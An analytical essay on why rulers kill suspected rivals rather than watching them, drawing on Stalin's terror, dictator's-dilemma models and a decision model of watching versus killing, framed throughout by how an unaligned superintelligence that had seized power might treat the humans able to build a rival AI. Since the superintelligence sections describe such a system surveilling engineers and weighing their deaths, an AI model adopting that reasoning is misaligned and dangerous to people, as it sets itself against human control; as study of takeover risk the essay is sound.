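# Watching potential rivals instead of killing them: from dictators to a superintelligence

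## Why a ruler cannot tell who is loyal

Killing on suspicion means killing people because they might be enemies, knowing that many are not. Dictators have done it on a large scale, most notoriously in Stalin's terror of the 1930s, and part of the usual explanation is that they could not tell who was loyal. A ruler who could pick out his real enemies would seem to have little to gain from killing anyone else.

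People who study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) worry that a machine that had taken power from humans might kill people because some of them could build another machine like it. It might also see far more of what people do than any secret police has, but it is not obvious whether that would lead it to kill fewer people or only to kill more efficiently. The literature on human rulers is longer, and it begins with the puzzle of why powerful rulers know so little about their own support.

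### The dictator's dilemma

The economist Ronald Wintrobe (1998) named this problem in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, a chapter of his book *The Political Economy of Dictatorship*. His starting point is that neither threats nor money can show a dictator whether his subjects worship him or only act as if they do because he can command it. Wintrobe's example is the emperor Nero, who was prouder of his lyre playing than of anything else he had done. Greek cities that held musical contests began sending him every prize for the lyre. Their delegates begged him to sing after dinner and applauded loudly, and he decided that only the Greeks really listened to music. Some of them may have enjoyed it, but Nero had no way to find out, since nobody who disliked his playing had any reason to tell him.

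The dilemma arises when a ruler punishes dissent to make himself safer. People who dislike him stop complaining, and many pose as supporters, according to Caplan (1999), an economist who reviewed Wintrobe's book. Since friends and enemies now both praise the ruler, he learns very little from praise, and he knows this because he frightened them. He has less idea than before of how many enemies he has, and if he responds by punishing more, he loses still more information. Wintrobe concluded that the greater a dictator's power, "the more reason he or she has to be afraid."

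In *How to understand, and deal with dictatorship* (2001), a summary of his theory, Wintrobe concluded that repression is not enough to keep a regime in place. Successful dictators typically also rule with the loyal support of some groups while they repress others, and they have to secure that loyalty with rewards. Caplan compares the method to efficiency wages, where a firm pays a worker more than he could earn elsewhere so that he has something to lose if he is caught shirking. A dictator can do the same with jobs and privileges, and it works better for him than for a firm because his subjects have fewer alternatives. With this method, the ruler does not need to know what a man privately thinks of him, as long as the man would be worse off under anyone else. The arrangement is still shaky, since neither side can readily trust the other's promises and nobody can easily punish a dictator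 who breaks his.

How much a ruler relies on repression also depends on what he wants. In an earlier article, *The Tinpot and the Totalitarian* (1990), Wintrobe distinguished a "tinpot" dictator, who wants to spend as little as possible on staying in office and enjoy its luxuries, from a totalitarian one, who wants as much power over people as he can get. In the model, a tinpot dictator represses more when the economy declines, while a totalitarian one represses less. Caplan doubts that Soviet history supports the prediction about totalitarian dictators.

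Other writers have gone further and used the same lack of information to explain why rulers kill on suspicion, though the dilemma itself does not force a ruler to do so. A ruler who can neither believe what people tell him nor afford to buy everyone's loyalty can kill the kinds of people among whom he expects to find enemies, and accept that most of his victims will be harmless.

Caplan also criticizes Wintrobe's economics on the grounds that most people who hate a regime have no material reason to fight it. If it falls, the bystander enjoys the new freedom as much as the dissident who risked his life. Those who do take the risk mostly do so because they think it right, and that is hard to predict from anyone's circumstances. So even a ruler with a complete list of the discontented would still have to work out which few of them were going to act.

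### Whether the dilemma is real

In December 1989 the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceauşescu addressed a crowd from a balcony in Bucharest. His party officials had assembled the crowd, but it jeered him, and within four days he and his wife were dead. Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024) open *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* with this scene, which fits Wintrobe's theory well, but they point out that his conclusion does not follow automatically. Repression hides discontent, but it also gives the ruler police and soldiers who can prevent a revolt. They use a small mathematical model to find out which of these opposing effects is stronger.

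The model has a ruler and an opposition, and neither knows whether the ruler is popular. Both see a public signal, like a crowd that either cheers or jeers. A popular ruler always hears cheers, but an unpopular one sometimes does too, and more often in a more repressive regime. The ruler then decides whether to mobilise his security forces, and the opposition decides whether to challenge him. A challenge succeeds only if the ruler is unpopular and has not mobilised. Mobilising costs less in a repressive state, where the forces are already on the payroll.

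If the crowd jeers, everybody knows that the ruler is unpopular, so he mobilises. The dilemma arises when the crowd cheers. Let *p* be the chance, before anyone hears the crowd, that the ruler is popular, and *q* the chance that an unpopular ruler gets cheers anyway. Once the crowd has cheered, the chance that he is popular is *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*). As repression pushes *q* towards 1, this chance falls back towards *p*, and at *q* = 1 nobody learns anything from the cheering.

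A ruler who doubts that his public support is sincere can mobilise or hold back. If he mobilises, he may be guarding against a threat that does not exist, which Gehlbach and colleagues call an error of commission. If he holds back, he may lose power to a real threat, which is an error of omission. His choice depends on how repressive the regime already is. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic. They assume that *p* is 30%, that the opposition will challenge a ruler who has not mobilised if it thinks he is more than 40% likely to be unpopular, and that holding power is worth 1 to the ruler before subtracting the cost of mobilising.

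| Regime | Chance that an unpopular ruler hears cheers (*q*) | Chance that he is popular, given cheers | Value to him of mobilising | What happens after cheers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly repressive | 20% | 68% | 0.1 | The opposition believes the cheers and does not challenge; he has no need to mobilise |
| Moderately repressive | 50% | 46% | 0.4 | He bets that the cheers are sincere; the opposition bets that they are not, and challenges |
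| Highly repressive | 90% | 32% | 0.8 | He mobilises, whether or not there is a threat; the opposition does not challenge |

In the middle row, the ruler knowingly risks losing power by not mobilising, because his 0.46 probability of keeping power is better than the net payoff of 0.4 from mobilising. Gehlbach and colleagues place Ceauşescu here. This case arises only if the ruler was fairly unlikely to be popular to begin with, and it is the only case in the basic model in which a ruler ever falls. The highly repressive ruler knows least about his support but never loses power, because mobilising has become so easy that he does it every time. On this account, Wintrobe was right that repression leaves a ruler knowing less, but that does not make the most repressive ruler the least secure.

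Part of the trouble in the middle row is that the opposition, like the ruler, doesn't believe the public's cheers. A partly rigged election can help. The ruler designs it so that he always wins if he is popular, and wins by fraud only some of the time if he is not, rarely enough that a victory still convinces the opposition. With the middle row's figures, he can steal the election 57% of the time when he is unpopular, and his chance of keeping power without mobilising rises from 46% to 77%. In the model, having this tool can lead him to build either a milder or a more repressive state, depending on how easily he can build up his forces. The abstract of the version in the *American Journal of Political Science*, *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* (2025), stresses that managing information this way can allow more repression.

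The model leaves out the ruler's doubts about individuals, which matter a good deal when he kills on suspicion. Its ruler is unsure only of his own popularity in the country as a whole, and never has to decide whether a particular colonel is loyal. Mobilising troops is also not the same as killing anyone. Understanding how a ruler judges individuals requires looking at his inner circle, where the danger is usually greater, since insiders remove far more dictators than popular uprisings do.

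### The capable subordinate

A ruler cannot watch for plots alone, so he needs competent ministers and security chiefs. *Dictators and their Viziers* (Egorov and Sonin, 2011) models the risk of relying on them. A competent vizier (a sultan's chief minister) can tell a dangerous plotter from a hopeless one, but this also lets him judge when he would gain by joining a plot. A mediocre vizier is worse at judging this, which makes him safer to employ.

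A ruler cannot secure loyalty with promises and threats, because he can punish a traitor only if he survives the treason. A vizier therefore has the most reason to join plots that would leave nobody to punish him. Egorov and Sonin conclude that rulers, especially weak ones, choose mediocre but loyal men over competent ones. It seems to follow that an insecure ruler also knows less about everyone else, because he has put a poor judge of plotters in charge of finding them. A later model, in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, adds a feedback loop. Repression lowers the immediate threat but raises the stakes of losing power, so the dictator favours loyalty over competence even more and becomes more likely to make bad decisions.

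One of the vizier paper's two authors called it a "toy model" in a 2013 Moscow Times article, *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent*. Such models give a rough idea of how things work but are often no use for precise estimates or forecasts.

In Egorov and Sonin's model, the threat comes from an outsider whom the vizier might help. Gehlbach's *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present* describes work in progress with Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja in which the right-hand man may seize power for himself. Some rulers then do best without a right-hand man. Idi Amin of Uganda had no regular one in his eight years in power. Gehlbach's explanation is that a bumbling ruler cannot count on winning a contest for power, so he would have to pay a deputy more to stay loyal than the deputy was worth. Most rulers settle for someone of middling ability, as Stalin did with Vyacheslav Molotov. A very able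 ruler can keep a very able deputy, as Kemal Atatürk did with İsmet İnönü for most of his fifteen years in power in Turkey. In these cases, a deputy may be sincerely loyal today and turn on the ruler in five years, when the opportunity comes, so examining his present opinions would not reveal the threat.

### Potential rivals of a superintelligence

A potential rival is someone who has not acted against the ruler but could later. For a dictator, this mainly means a general or minister close enough to replace him, but also anyone else who might lead a revolt. An unaligned superintelligence is an AI far more capable than humans at almost everything, whose goals are not the ones its makers intended. If one took power, humans by themselves might be no match for it, but they would have already built one superintelligence, and a second with different goals could be a serious opponent. The first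 one's potential rivals would therefore mainly be the humans who might build the second. The forum thread *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?* describes a disagreement among AI researchers about how it would treat them, with Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky on one side and Paul Christiano on the other.

Either kind of ruler could use monitoring, the continuous collection and reading of information about what people do, say and plan, for screening or for interdiction. Screening means sorting people into threats and non-threats, as when a secret policeman reads officers' letters to learn which of them hate the ruler. Interdiction means stopping a hostile act after it has begun and before it succeeds, as when guards block a column of tanks on its way to the palace. A superintelligence might screen by predicting which engineers would try to build a rival, and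 interdict by cutting the power to a data centre where they had started. Wintrobe's dilemma is a failure of screening. Interdiction does not require knowing what anyone thinks, but the ruler must notice the act and reach it in time. A ruler who can do that reliably can choose containment, which means leaving people alive and using monitoring and interdiction to keep them from becoming rivals.

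## How poor information led to mass killing under Stalin

Between August 1937 and November 1938, the Soviet secret police, the NKVD, shot several hundred thousand people, most of them ordinary citizens with no obvious means of threatening Stalin. *Rational dictators and the killing of innocents* (Gregory, Schröder and Sonin, 2011) argues that a sane dictator who wanted only to stay in power could have done the same. If he has poor information about who his enemies are, he will kill people knowing that some of them are innocent. Other writers have attributed the killing to Stalin's paranoia or his violent upbringing. A longer working paper by the same three economists, *Dictators, Repression and the Median Citizen* (2007), gives the details of their model.

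### The model

The population consists of enemies, who would like to overthrow the dictator, and "passives", who will put up with him. Enemies make up a share α, which is less than half. The dictator can survive as long as α is no higher than a threshold θ, so a secure dictator has a high θ. If α is below θ, he has no reason to kill anyone. If it is above θ, he can either hold an election and risk losing it, or "eliminate" people until the share of enemies falls to θ. Elimination covers prison camps and exile as well as execution, and he loses something with each person he eliminates, such as their labour.

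The dictator knows how many enemies there are, but not who they are. His secret police label each person as an enemy or as harmless, and each label is correct with probability ρ, which is greater than one half. Suppose that 100 people in a population of 1,000 are enemies, and that the police are right 80% of the time. They correctly label 80 of the enemies, but they also label 180 of the 900 harmless people as enemies (false alarms). Only 80 of the 260 people labeled as enemies, or 31%, really are enemies, because harmless people outnumber enemies nine to one.

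In general, the share of real enemies among people labelled enemies is *s* = ρα / (ρα + (1 − ρ)(1 − α)). If the dictator eliminates a fraction *m* of the population from this group, he removes *sm* enemies and leaves a population of 1 − *m*. To reduce the remaining share of enemies to θ, he has to eliminate a fraction *m* = (α − θ) / (*s* − θ). The table below applies this formula to the same 1,000 people, on the invented assumption that the dictator can tolerate 5% enemies and kills everyone he eliminates.

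| Accuracy of the police (ρ) | People he kills | Enemies among them | Harmless people among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 321 | 66 | 255 |
| 80% | 194 | 60 | 134 |
| 95% | 80 | 54 | 26 |
| 99% | 58 | 53 | 5 |
| 100% | 53 | 53 | 0 |

At 80% accuracy, the dictator kills almost twice as many people as there are enemies, and 40 enemies survive. He knows in advance that about two thirds of his victims will be harmless, but not which ones.

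As accuracy rises, he kills fewer people, and most of the lives this saves are those of harmless people. But he does not stop killing. With perfect information he still kills 53 enemies, because that is how many he has to remove to be safe. (The working paper puts this number at α − θ, which would be 50 here, but that ignores the shrinking of the population as people die.)

In the model, better information also makes repression more attractive compared with holding an election, because the dictator can reach safety with fewer eliminations. A dictator might risk an election if his police were poorly informed but prefer to kill if they were well informed. Gregory and colleagues do not think Stalin ever seriously considered an election. Lenin had allowed one in November 1917, in which his party won about a quarter of the votes, and he shut down the resulting assembly after one day.

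Nothing in the model allows the dictator to leave a suspected enemy alive and watch him.

### Three campaigns

Gregory and colleagues compare the model with three campaigns against ordinary citizens, using secret police records that became available after the Soviet Union collapsed. The table gives their figures, rounded to the nearest thousand, and their judgements about the quantities in the model.

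| Campaign | Enemies, as Stalin saw them | Stalin's security | Accuracy | Quota | Shot | Imprisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against the kulaks, January–May 1930 | About 3% of rural households | Lower | Higher | 60,000 in all | 18,000 | 47,000 |
| Mass operations, 1937–38 | Many, poorly defined | Higher | Lower | 76,000 to shoot, 193,000 to imprison | 387,000 | 381,000 |
| National operations, 1937–38 | Many, easy to identify | Lower than in the mass operations | Extremely high | None | 247,000 | 97,000 |

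Stalin expected the kulaks, the wealthier peasants, to resist his collective farms. His government set quotas, which it called "limits", for how many kulaks to shoot or imprison, and it refused when regions such as the Urals asked for higher ones. It had also deported about 100,000 families by May 1930. The party leadership complained when local officials seized property from peasants of average wealth, and the police checked tax records when peasants appealed.

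In 1937 the government took much less care. According to Gregory's *Lenin's Brain*, Stalin sent a secret telegram on 3 July giving 65 regions five days to list enemies "to be shot". On 30 July the head of the NKVD, Nikolai Yezhov, issued Order 00447, which gave each region one quota for executions and another for the camps. The order also created the "troikas", which Orton's *NKVD Order No. 00447 (English Translation)* (2023) describes as three-man panels of NKVD officers. Their job was to approve the police's recommended sentences without a trial.

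The order invited regions to ask for higher quotas, and many did. Western Siberia started with a quota of 5,000 executions, and by October 1938 its troikas had sentenced almost 14,000 people to death. Yezhov had planned an operation of four months, but it lasted fifteen. A page on the website The Dmitriev Affair, *Yezhov’s initial quotas for 1st and 2nd category arrests, July 1937*, which draws on the historian Nicolas Werth, points out that the final number of executions was five times the original quota, while the number of people sent to the camps only doubled. (A second count in the working paper gives somewhat lower totals for the operation, with about 353,000 executions.)

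The national operations, which began at about the same time, targeted Poles, Germans, Latvians and other minorities, many of them in border regions. They had no central quotas. Gregory and colleagues suggest that the police did not need quotas because they could look up who belonged to each nationality and work through the list.

The judgement that accuracy fell between 1930 and 1937 is surprising, because the police had far more information in 1937. By the end of the decade, about 500,000 informants were reporting to the NKVD, and 50 million people had internal passports that recorded their class and background. But the kulaks targeted in 1930 had been fairly easy to recognise from their land and livestock, while Order 00447 targeted vague groups like "socially dangerous elements". People denounced neighbours for private reasons, and officers arrested people whose apartments they wanted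 and tortured prisoners into naming others.

Soviet leaders' own statements are also direct evidence that they knew they were killing harmless people. Yezhov told his officers it was "better that ten innocent people should suffer than one spy get away". Stalin said of party members that the goal would be achieved even if only 5% of those killed were really enemies. In the model, killing with that accuracy makes a dictator safer only if enemies are less than 5% of the population to begin with, since otherwise killing at random would work just as well.

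### How far the archives support the model

In a short summary of the research, *The dictator's approach to electoral patterns* (Sonin, 2008) says that the facts are consistent with the model but cannot prove it. Three campaigns, all in one country within about a decade, could not support a stronger claim, and even the consistency is less impressive than it sounds.

One problem is that the quantities in the model have no numerical values. Gregory and colleagues judge that Stalin was more secure in 1937 than in 1930, which according to the model should have meant fewer deaths. There were many more, so they argue that a larger number of enemies and worse information outweighed his greater security. This may be true, but if the killing had fallen, they could have said his security outweighed the other factors. They also treat the huge quotas of 1937 as a sign of how many enemies Stalin thought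 he had, although the quotas are part of what the model is meant to explain. The working paper also at one point lists 1937 among Stalin's periods of high insecurity.

Gregory and colleagues also look at the share of people arrested who were sent to a camp or shot. In a variant of their model, the police arrest people at random and then label them, and they convict a larger share when their information is worse. This share cannot exceed 50% in the variant. Police who labelled people by tossing a coin would convict half of them, and police who did any better would convict fewer, because most of the population is harmless. The actual share was about a third in 1930 and 85% in 1937. The increase seems to fit the variant, but the 1937 figure is too high, so the police that year can't have been sorting people in the way the model assumes. They may have chosen their victims before arresting them,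 or they may have convicted nearly everyone regardless.

The national operations fit the model only because of how Gregory and colleagues define an enemy. The dictator in the model needs to know who would join a revolt, but the information in this campaign, which they rate as extremely good, was about who was Polish or German. They accept Stalin's view that belonging to the wrong nationality was enough to make someone an enemy, so they count almost no victims as innocent. By a more ordinary definition, very few were guilty. The historian Hiroaki Kuromiya, writing for the History News Network about his book *The Voices of the Dead*, says that nearly everyone executed in 1937–38 was innocent of the charges. The police also shot the largest share of their victims in this campaign, where the information was supposedly best (72%, compared with 50% in the mass operations and 28% in 1930). Even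 the nationalities were sometimes false. In the Perm region, the NKVD arrested 4,142 people in its operation against Germans, and only 390 of them were German.

The model also treats the number of enemies and the accuracy of the police as fixed, but killing can change both. Many of Stalin's supposed enemies in 1937 were peasants returning home with good reason to hate him, because his police had deported or imprisoned them a few years earlier. If repression leaves a dictator in an "informational bubble", as *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* suggests, it can also make the police less accurate.

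*Soviet History During the Great Terror*, a critical review of recent historical work, warns that officials worded their documents to suit the regime's ideology, which can mislead historians who take the terms literally. A file describing a man as an "anti-Soviet element" is evidence of how the police classified him, but not of what he thought. The archives do support the claim that Stalin and Yezhov considered the deaths of innocent people acceptable, but they are much weaker evidence that poor information determined how many people died.

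### Other explanations

Some of Stalin's killing may have been a way of making people work. *Mass Purges* (Montagnes and Wolton, 2019) models an autocrat with many subordinates, such as party members or officials, only some of whom share his aims. He judges them by their performance. Purging those who perform badly removes some who don't share his aims and frightens everyone else into working harder. Performance keeps improving as the punishment becomes more violent, but frightened people work hard whatever they believe, so he learns less about them from their performance. In the model, a mild purge hits a well-defined group, while in a violent one no level of performance guarantees safety. More violence improves the selection of subordinates only if there was little violence to begin with, so an autocrat might keep purging for the extra effort after it has stopped helping him find the right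 people.

This fits the purge of the Communist Party better than the mass operations. Stalin's police arrested 1,108 of the 1,966 delegates to the 1934 party congress and executed 848 of them, and every surviving official could see what had happened. In the mass operations, the police shot peasants at night in remote places and told their relatives that they had gone to prison, which was not a good way to motivate other peasants. Gregory and colleagues deliberately leave the party purge out of their analysis, so the two models mostly explain the deaths of different people.

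The same objection applies in part to the economic historian Mark Harrison's argument about reputation. *Stalin and Our Times* (Harrison 2005) explains that if subordinates know a dictator weighs what he would lose by each punishment, they can work out how much they can get away with. A dictator who seems cruel and a little crazy gets more obedience and loses less, and it helps if his choice of victims is unpredictable. Harrison also thinks that a dictator who dislikes risk would rather see conspiracies that do not exist than miss one that does. That part of his argument does not require publicity, and it could apply to the peasants as well.

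The police may also have manufactured many of the enemies. In *Fact and Fantasy in Soviet Records* (2016), Harrison argues that Soviet leaders let their investigators manipulate facts, but only within strict limits that the leaders set and sometimes changed. In 1937 those limits were very loose. Interrogators had to produce confessions that named accomplices. One prisoner in Novosibirsk implicated five other people. If each of them had named five more, and so on, the third round of confessions would have produced 125 new suspects. An officer who did not pursue new suspects risked being arrested for sympathising with the enemy. Yezhov replaced the head of the NKVD in Ukraine, who had already arrested 160,000 people, with someone more fanatical.

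This accounts for how far the operation exceeded its quotas, which Gregory and colleagues admit their model does not explain. The party's top committee, the Politburo, approved quota increases of about 184,000 people, and the NKVD approved about 301,000 more without it. The NKVD's additions don't mean that Stalin had lost control, since he stopped the operation with one decree when he wanted it to end, in November 1938. Some historians have argued that the pressure for mass killing came from regional party bosses. If so, those bosses badly misjudged their own interests, since almost none of the early regional party secretaries survived.

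Other historians, including Oleg Khlevnyuk, emphasise Stalin's fear of a coming war. Stalin worried about a "fifth column" of people inside the country who would help an invader, and he remarked that it takes a thousand people to build a bridge but only one to destroy it. His deputy Molotov later defended the terror on these grounds. Harrison quotes him as saying that Stalin had also punished people who "vacillated" and might have deserted at a critical moment, and as asking what it mattered if "one or two extra heads were chopped off".

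Fear of war explains the national operations well, because they concentrated on people with ties to foreign countries. In the autumn of 1937, Stalin also moved Koreans from the Soviet Far East to Central Asia so that they could not spy for Japan. Fear of war can also explain part of the mass operations, if Stalin expected former kulaks to side with an invader, though it is harder to see why he would have expected this of common criminals. Gregory and colleagues include the threat of war in their model as something that made Stalin less secure, so the two explanations partly overlap.

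### How much killing better information could have prevented

If Gregory and colleagues are right, better information would have saved many of the people the NKVD shot in the mass operations. In the invented example, raising accuracy from 70% to 100% reduces deaths from 321 to 53. But it would have saved very few people in the national operations, which accounted for almost 40% of the executions in the two campaigns combined. The police already knew most of what they wanted to know about those victims, and Gregory and colleagues found no record of any official trying to check whether they were innocent.

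If the police were inventing enemies, the government already had better information than it was using. Relatives of arrested people were sending the state prosecutor 50,000 to 60,000 letters a month protesting their innocence, and officials treated the letters with indifference. More accurate files would not have helped much while an officer's survival depended on making arrests. If Stalin had wanted fewer victims, he could have used the letters to check on his police, as his government had used peasants' appeals in 1930.

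A ruler who uses purges to make people work might purge loyal officials for being lazy, even if he knew exactly who was loyal. If he could see how hard each official worked, he would only need to punish the lazy ones, and few would be lazy once they knew he could see this. He would still threaten people with death, but he would rarely have to carry out the threat.

Information about what people currently thought was least likely to save them when the motive for killing was fear of a fifth column. The people Molotov described had not betrayed anybody, and many had probably never considered it, so even a perfect informant would have had nothing to report. To feel safe leaving them alive, Stalin would have needed to predict what they would do during an invasion, or to trust his police to catch saboteurs before they acted.

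## How better information changes the choice between watching and killing

Gregory and colleagues' model leaves out containment. Whether containing a suspect serves the watcher better than killing him depends on how dangerous he is, how serious the drawbacks of each precaution are and how often watching fails. The small model below, invented for this report, shows how these factors combine. Its numbers are illustrative, not estimates.

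### The cost of each option

Take a single person whom the ruler might treat as a potential rival, and let

- *p* be the chance that he becomes a rival who will succeed unless somebody stops him
- *L* be the ruler's loss if a rival succeeds
- *K* be the cost of killing him, including his lost labour and any trouble his death causes
- *m* be the cost of watching him for as long as he might be a threat
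- *r* be the share of real threats that watching fails to stop.

The ruler's expected loss is *pL* from leaving the rival alone, *K* from killing him, and *m* + *rpL* from watching him. The last has two terms because the ruler loses *m* to surveillance and still loses *L* in the rare case where it fails.

The ruler expects to lose less by watching him than by leaving him alone if *m* + *rpL* < *pL*, which means that *p* is above *m* / ((1 − *r*)*L*). He expects to lose less by watching than by killing if *m* + *rpL* < *K*, which means that *p* is below (*K* − *m*) / (*rL*). Between these two limits, the ruler does best by watching. The table uses *L* = 1,000,000, *K* = 100, *m* = 1 and *r* = 0.001, which means that watching fails to stop one threat in a thousand.

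| Chance that he becomes a rival (*p*) | Cost of leaving him alone | Cost of watching | Cost of killing | Cheapest without monitoring | Cheapest with monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 1 | 100 | Leave alone | Leave alone |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 1.01 | 100 | Leave alone | Watch |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 2 | 100 | Kill | Watch |
| 1 in 20 | 50,000 | 51 | 100 | Kill | Watch |
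| 1 in 5 | 200,000 | 201 | 100 | Kill | Kill |

Without monitoring, the ruler kills everyone whose *p* is above 1 in 10,000. With it, he kills only those above about 1 in 10. He also starts watching people he used to ignore, down to a *p* of about 1 in a million.

Doctors use a similar model to decide whether to treat a patient. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease*, a study of general practitioners, traces it to a 1980 article by Pauker and colleagues. In this model, the doctor does nothing if a disease is unlikely enough, treats it without a test if it is likely enough, and tests only if the probability is in between.

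Courts face a similar choice. In Cook County, Illinois, a judge can release a defendant before trial, jail him, or make him wear a tracking bracelet on his ankle. In *Release, Detain, or Surveil?*, Rivera (2022) compared the results using the near-random assignment of defendants to judges. Rivera found that the bracelet was probably an adequate substitute for jail. It was much less clear that it prevented enough serious crime to justify using it on people who would otherwise have been released, especially those most likely to go free. This fits the idea that watching is worthwhile only above some level of risk, though a wrongly jailed person, unlike a dead one, can be released. Monitoring also led to more new cases for breaking bond conditions than release did.

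### When the ruler still kills

The limits move a good deal when the costs change. In each row below, the values not mentioned are the same as before.

| Case | Kills above this *p* without monitoring | Starts watching at | Kills above this *p* with monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 |
| Stakes a thousand times higher (*L* = 1 billion) | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 10,000 |
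| Watching fails 10% of the time | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 900,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Watching fails 1 time in 20,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | Kills nobody |
| Killing costs less than watching (*K* = 0.5) | 1 in 2 million | Never | 1 in 2 million |

If the stakes rise a thousandfold, a ruler with surveillance kills anyone whose *p* is above 1 in 10,000, the same threshold he had without surveillance at the original stakes. A ruler who would lose everything permanently if a rival succeeded might face stakes this high. Surveillance still spares many people, because without it he would kill anyone above 1 in 10 million. It raises the threshold for killing by a factor of (1 − *m*/*K*) / *r*, which doesn't depend on *L*. If *m* is much smaller than *K*, the factor is roughly 1/*r*, so surveillance that misses one threat in a thousand raises the threshold about a thousandfold at any stakes.

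To spare someone who will certainly try to overthrow him, the ruler needs *r* to be below (*K* − *m*)/*L*. That limit is about 1 in 10,000 with the original values and about 1 in 10 million with the higher stakes.

In the last row, the ruler never watches anyone. Watching can be the lowest-cost option for someone only if *m* is less than (1 − *r*)*K*, a condition that again does not depend on *L*. Even perfect surveillance will not save a person if killing him costs less than watching him.

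The model overstates the benefit of killing by assuming that it removes all the danger a person poses. The target might escape, or his death might turn his brother into a rival. If killing left half as much risk as watching does, the upper limit would double, to about 1 in 5. If killing left just as much risk as watching, the ruler would never choose to kill anyone whom he could watch for less.

The model also treats each person separately, although much of the cost of surveillance may lie in building the system. Suppose killing costs 100 per person, while a surveillance system costs 1 million to build, costs nothing to run and never fails. A ruler with 1,000 suspects would rather kill them all, for 100,000. With 100,000 suspects, killing them would cost 10 million, so he would build the system. Treating people separately also hides the danger from conspiracies, where one failure of surveillance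 can free a whole group to act. And *p* has to cover the whole time a person stays alive, because small risks add up.

### Finding threats and stopping them

In the model, watching means interdiction, which is stopping an attempt that has already begun. Screening, which is finding out who the threats are, has a different effect. A ruler who can screen but not interdict can deal with a known threat only by killing him.

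Suppose one person in a group of 1,000 is a threat, but the ruler doesn't know which one. Each person's *p* is 1 in 1,000, so at the original costs he kills them all, at a total cost of 100,000, to avoid a loss of 1 million. If he could screen them perfectly, he would kill only the one threat. Now suppose a group of 20,000 also contains one threat. Killing everyone would cost 2 million, so without screening, he leaves them alone and takes the risk. With perfect screening, he would find the one threat and kill only that person.

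Screening therefore makes killing more selective but extends it to threats the ruler used to ignore. Across the two groups, deaths fall from 1,000 to two, but one of those two is the threat in the larger group, who used to be safe. Screening could even increase total deaths in a country with enough people whom the ruler used to ignore. If there were 1,000 groups like the larger one, totaling 20 million people, he would kill 1,001 people instead of 1,000. The victims in those larger groups would all be real threats only if the screening made no mistakes.

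The medical model is closer to screening than to interdiction. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* applies the model to tuberculosis and includes the test's accuracy in the calculation. The test benefits patients only by helping the doctor treat sick people and leave healthy ones alone. A ruler who screens potential rivals is likewise deciding which ones to kill.

With interdiction, the ruler could watch both groups and kill nobody. This would cost 23,000 in total, with 21,000 for the watching and 2,000 for the chance of missing one of the two threats. Killing the smaller group and ignoring the larger one would cost an average of 1.1 million. But if the same surveillance also identified the two threats, he could kill them for 200 and avoid the 2,000 for the chance of missing one. He would let them live only if watching failed less than about once in 10,000 times.

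A ruler may find it hard to learn when a coup is coming without also learning who is involved. If he intercepts a letter about the plan, he learns when to close the roads to the palace, but he also learns who wrote the letter.

### Deterrence

People who expect to be caught may not try anything, which lowers *p*. In the first table, the ruler kills someone who has a 1 in 5 chance of becoming a rival. If knowing about the surveillance made that person ten times less likely to try, the expected loss from watching him would fall from 201 to 21, and the ruler would let him live. Surveillance deters him only if he believes that doing nothing will keep him safe, so a ruler who also kills harmless people weakens the deterrent.

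Dragu and Lupu (2020), in *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, model a government and an opposition that respond to each other in this way. The government chooses how much effort to put into preventing the opposition from organising, and the opposition chooses how much to put into organising. New technology can make both easier, since activists can use phones to plan a protest and the police can use the same phones to find them. The figures below come from an invented example of their model. Each side's chance of success equals its effort, and that effort lowers its payoff by the square of the effort. New technology then halves this loss for one side or both.

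| What technology makes cheaper | Chance that the government prevents organising | Opposition's chance of success if it organises | Chance that the government falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% | 40% | 32% |
| Prevention | 33% | 33% | 22% |
| Organising | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Both | 50% | 50% | 25% |

When prevention becomes easier, the opposition tries less hard, because its efforts are more likely to be wasted. Dragu and Lupu call this a chilling effect. The government puts more effort into prevention in every case. It does so even when the technology helps only its opponents, because it then expects more trouble from them. Dragu and Lupu prove that this increase in prevention holds generally in their model. The government's chance of losing power can increase or decrease.

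They also suggest that this could mean less killing, because mass atrocities tend to happen after an opposition has mobilised, while prevention tends to take the form of surveillance and censorship. But this describes how governments usually behave and does not follow from the model, in which preventive effort is a single quantity that could go into reading messages or into killing the people who wrote them. The NKVD's mass operations were also preventive, and most of the people it shot had not organised anything.

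Better detection does not always deter people, either. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga et al., 2020) models a defender who may not know who attacked him. Deterrence improves if he has fewer false alarms, or if he misses attacks that he would otherwise have blamed on the wrong attacker. But it can get worse if he detects more attacks where the attacker is hard to identify, or if he insists on too much certainty about who was responsible. A ruler who learns that somebody has sabotaged a power station gains little if he cannot work out who did it.

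### Uncertainty and preventive war

States sometimes start a preventive war, attacking a rival before it becomes stronger. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, argue that the risk of such a war depends on whether a state can see its rival's growth in power coming. The usual explanation is that a large and rapid shift in power is enough to cause one. Most such shifts come from a state's decision to invest in its military. If its adversary could see that decision perfectly, the threat of an attack would deter the investment, and there would be no war. If the state can invest in secret, it may be tempted to hide its new weapons until they are ready. Its adversary knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence that any weapons exist.

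On the academic blog Duck of Minerva, the political scientist David Lake points out that the model depends on new weapons taking time to affect the balance of power, which gives the adversary a window in which to attack. He says preventive war is more likely when the adversary would lose little by attacking, the attack would be effective, and the adversary is very uncertain about the weapons programme. For a ruler choosing between watching and killing, these conditions correspond to a low *K*, killing that leaves little risk behind, and a high *r*.

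Debs and Monteiro's result is the best reason in this literature to think that good surveillance could replace killing on suspicion, but it depends on two conditions. The watcher must be willing to attack if he sees the other side arming, and the other side must be able to avoid an attack by not arming. Someone whom a ruler fears for what he might do in a future crisis cannot avoid suspicion this way, because he isn't yet doing anything he could stop.

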